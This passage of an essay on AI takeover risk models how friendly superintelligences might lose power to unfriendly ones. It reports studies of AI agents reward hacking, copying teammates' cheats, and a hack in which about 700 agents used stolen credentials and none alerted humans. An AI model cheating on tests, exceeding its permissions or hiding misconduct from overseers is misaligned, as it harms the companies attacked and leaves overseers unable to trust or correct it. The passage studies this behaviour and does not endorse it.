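A handicap can also build up for only so long. If Nesov's four billion galaxies have a hundred billion stars each, and the stars are about as bright as the Sun, they give off roughly 10³⁴ times as much energy as humanity uses now. An economy that started at today's size could therefore double its energy use only about 110 times before it was using all of that energy. The table shows what different levels of giving would mean for a friendly AI. The second column uses the penalties from the earlier example, and the third assumes no penalties.

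| Share given to humans | Unfriendly AIs take over if they hold more than | Size compared with an unfriendly AI after 110 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | one two-thousandth |
| 2% | 90% | 22% |
| 1% | 95% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 93% |

An AI that gives away a tenth of its income ends up with almost no share of power, while one that gives away a thousandth keeps nearly all of its share. The public-good problem also shrinks when humans need less. If humans needed 1 percent of all output, a friendly AI that started with half of all wealth could supply it for about 136 doublings of the economy, which is more than the resources of the stars would allow. A friendly AI that started with a tenth could supply 1 percent for only 20 doublings, but it could supply a thousandth for more than 200.

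If humans need only a fixed amount to stay alive and comfortable, a friendly AI's handicap from supporting them soon stops growing. Suppose the friendly AI and its rival each own 1,000 units and double every month, and humans need 1 unit a month. The friendly AI never falls more than about 0.1 percent behind its rival. If it could wait ten months before supporting humans, the gap would be about one part in a million. The selection argument is much stronger if humans are to have a real say over the future, because what the AI gives them must then grow with the economy.

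But humans would have to live through the delay. The friendly AI can't wait ten months to provide food and air, and pausing its work to spare the planet could put it far behind its rivals, as described earlier. Christiano's assumption also seems weakest here, because if the fastest way to grow is to cover the land with factories and let the planet overheat, a friendly AI can't copy it without killing the people it wants to protect.

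A friendly AI that put off giving humans anything would also look just like an unfriendly one. Monitors that punished every AI that gave humans nothing would punish it too. If they accepted a promise to give later, unfriendly AIs could make the same promise. A friendly AI might avoid this problem by letting others inspect its goals, if they could trust the inspection.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

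Selection changes each AI's share of power without changing its values. A friendly AI surrounded by unfriendly ones might also start to behave like them. Nobody can test this on superintelligences, but there is now a good deal of evidence about current AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, 17 in total with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems where one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

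When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 4 percent of agents cheated if their teammates had all been honest, and 94 percent cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat pass the automatic check. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat.

Permission may have influenced the agents more than a teammate's example. When Vaid told agents that code passing the tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing anyone else do so, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked, which may be why many copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

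Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. When the honest agents posted warnings instead of working silently, cheating reached only 12 percent.

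Warnings against cheating worked much better when they came early. In one experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, after an automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. If superintelligences behaved like this, friendly ones would need to object before any AI had robbed humans and got away with it.

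Some AIs resisted completely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. He also mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So one good result doesn't show that a model will resist in other settings.

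### What the agents that didn't attack were doing

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, described earlier, tested the same thing outside a planned experiment. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, examines the agents' messages and private reasoning. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't meant them to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

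Most of the other 500 agents probably missed the attack because they weren't active at the time, not because they refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening. None of them did, and one said that this wasn't its task.

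The agents generally knew they didn't have permission to carry out the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." That is close to what Vaid found, although the agents had other motives too. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents.

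Several agents helped by running experiments that could ruin their own chance of success, to gather information for the rest, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the common work to others. This is more generosity than Goedecke saw in the same incident, and more than Mohseni's model of public goods would predict. But the agents were generous to one another and not to the company they were attacking. Superintelligences that cooperated this well with one another could be more dangerous to humans as a result.

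The main model behind the 700 agents was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't released, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026). Near-copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so the agents weren't independent cases, and their behavior is stronger evidence about that model than about AIs in general. Many of the agents had also received impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look for a way round the rules.

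### Small groups that change everyone else

A minority can also influence a majority. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play a game. Two agents at a time each chose a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds and didn't know it belonged to a larger group, but whole groups still settled on one letter.

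The researchers then added agents that always chose a different letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. In groups of Meta's Llama 3 model, replacing a weak convention took only 2 percent of the group, or a single agent in a group of 48. With the older Llama 2, replacing a strong convention took 67 percent. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

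The models' switch to a new letter doesn't show that one committed friendly superintelligence could convert 47 others. The models had no reason to prefer any letter, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had. But an AI that wants Earth's resources would still want them if a minority objected.

The game better models rules that AIs follow mainly because they expect others to, such as the property rule that Assadi hopes will protect humans. A stubborn minority of friendly AIs might help establish such a rule, but an unfriendly one might overturn it just as easily. The groups also tended to settle on particular letters even when the same models, tested alone, showed no preference. Testing superintelligences one at a time might therefore not reveal which rules they would adopt together.

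### How superintelligences with settled goals might differ

The agents in these studies don't seem to have had settled goals that others then changed. Vaid's experiments didn't alter the models, and much of the effect disappeared when the setting changed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70 percent of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

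A superintelligence with a settled concern for humans would have no reason to behave badly just because another AI did. It can also foresee that humans would do worse if it stopped caring about them, so it should avoid changing itself in that way. Bostrom expects nearly any agent with lasting goals to protect them for this reason. A superintelligence can also check that each copy of itself is exact, which living things can't do.

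A friendly superintelligence's behaviour might still get worse even if its values stayed the same. Suppose eleven superintelligences agree to limit their waste heat so that Earth stays habitable, and five of them break the agreement. If Earth will overheat anyway, a friendly one that keeps to the limit would grow more slowly without protecting anyone. It might do better to break the limit too and use what it gains to build shelters. Cheating could then spread because of incentives, even if none of the superintelligences were inclined to imitate the others.

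Superintelligences might not have settled goals, either. One that kept learning from everything it met would resemble the agent that continued the same conversation more than a fresh agent with a few notes. It would probably also want to build more capable successors, and to pass on its concern for humans, it would have to solve the same problem its own developers faced. If it refused to build a successor until it was sure the successor would share that concern, less careful rivals could overtake it.

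Alignment would have to last for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues consider failures of alignment over thousands of years. An AI with a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing its concern for humans has only a 37 percent chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

Unfriendly AIs would also have trouble passing on their goals, but that wouldn't offset the loss of friendly AIs. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendliness is a narrow target, a friendly AI could easily produce an unfriendly successor, while an unfriendly AI would hardly ever produce a friendly one by accident. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of friendly AIs become unfriendly and 0.01 percent of unfriendly ones become friendly. Even if both groups grew at the same rate, the friendly share would eventually settle at about 1 percent, regardless of where it started.
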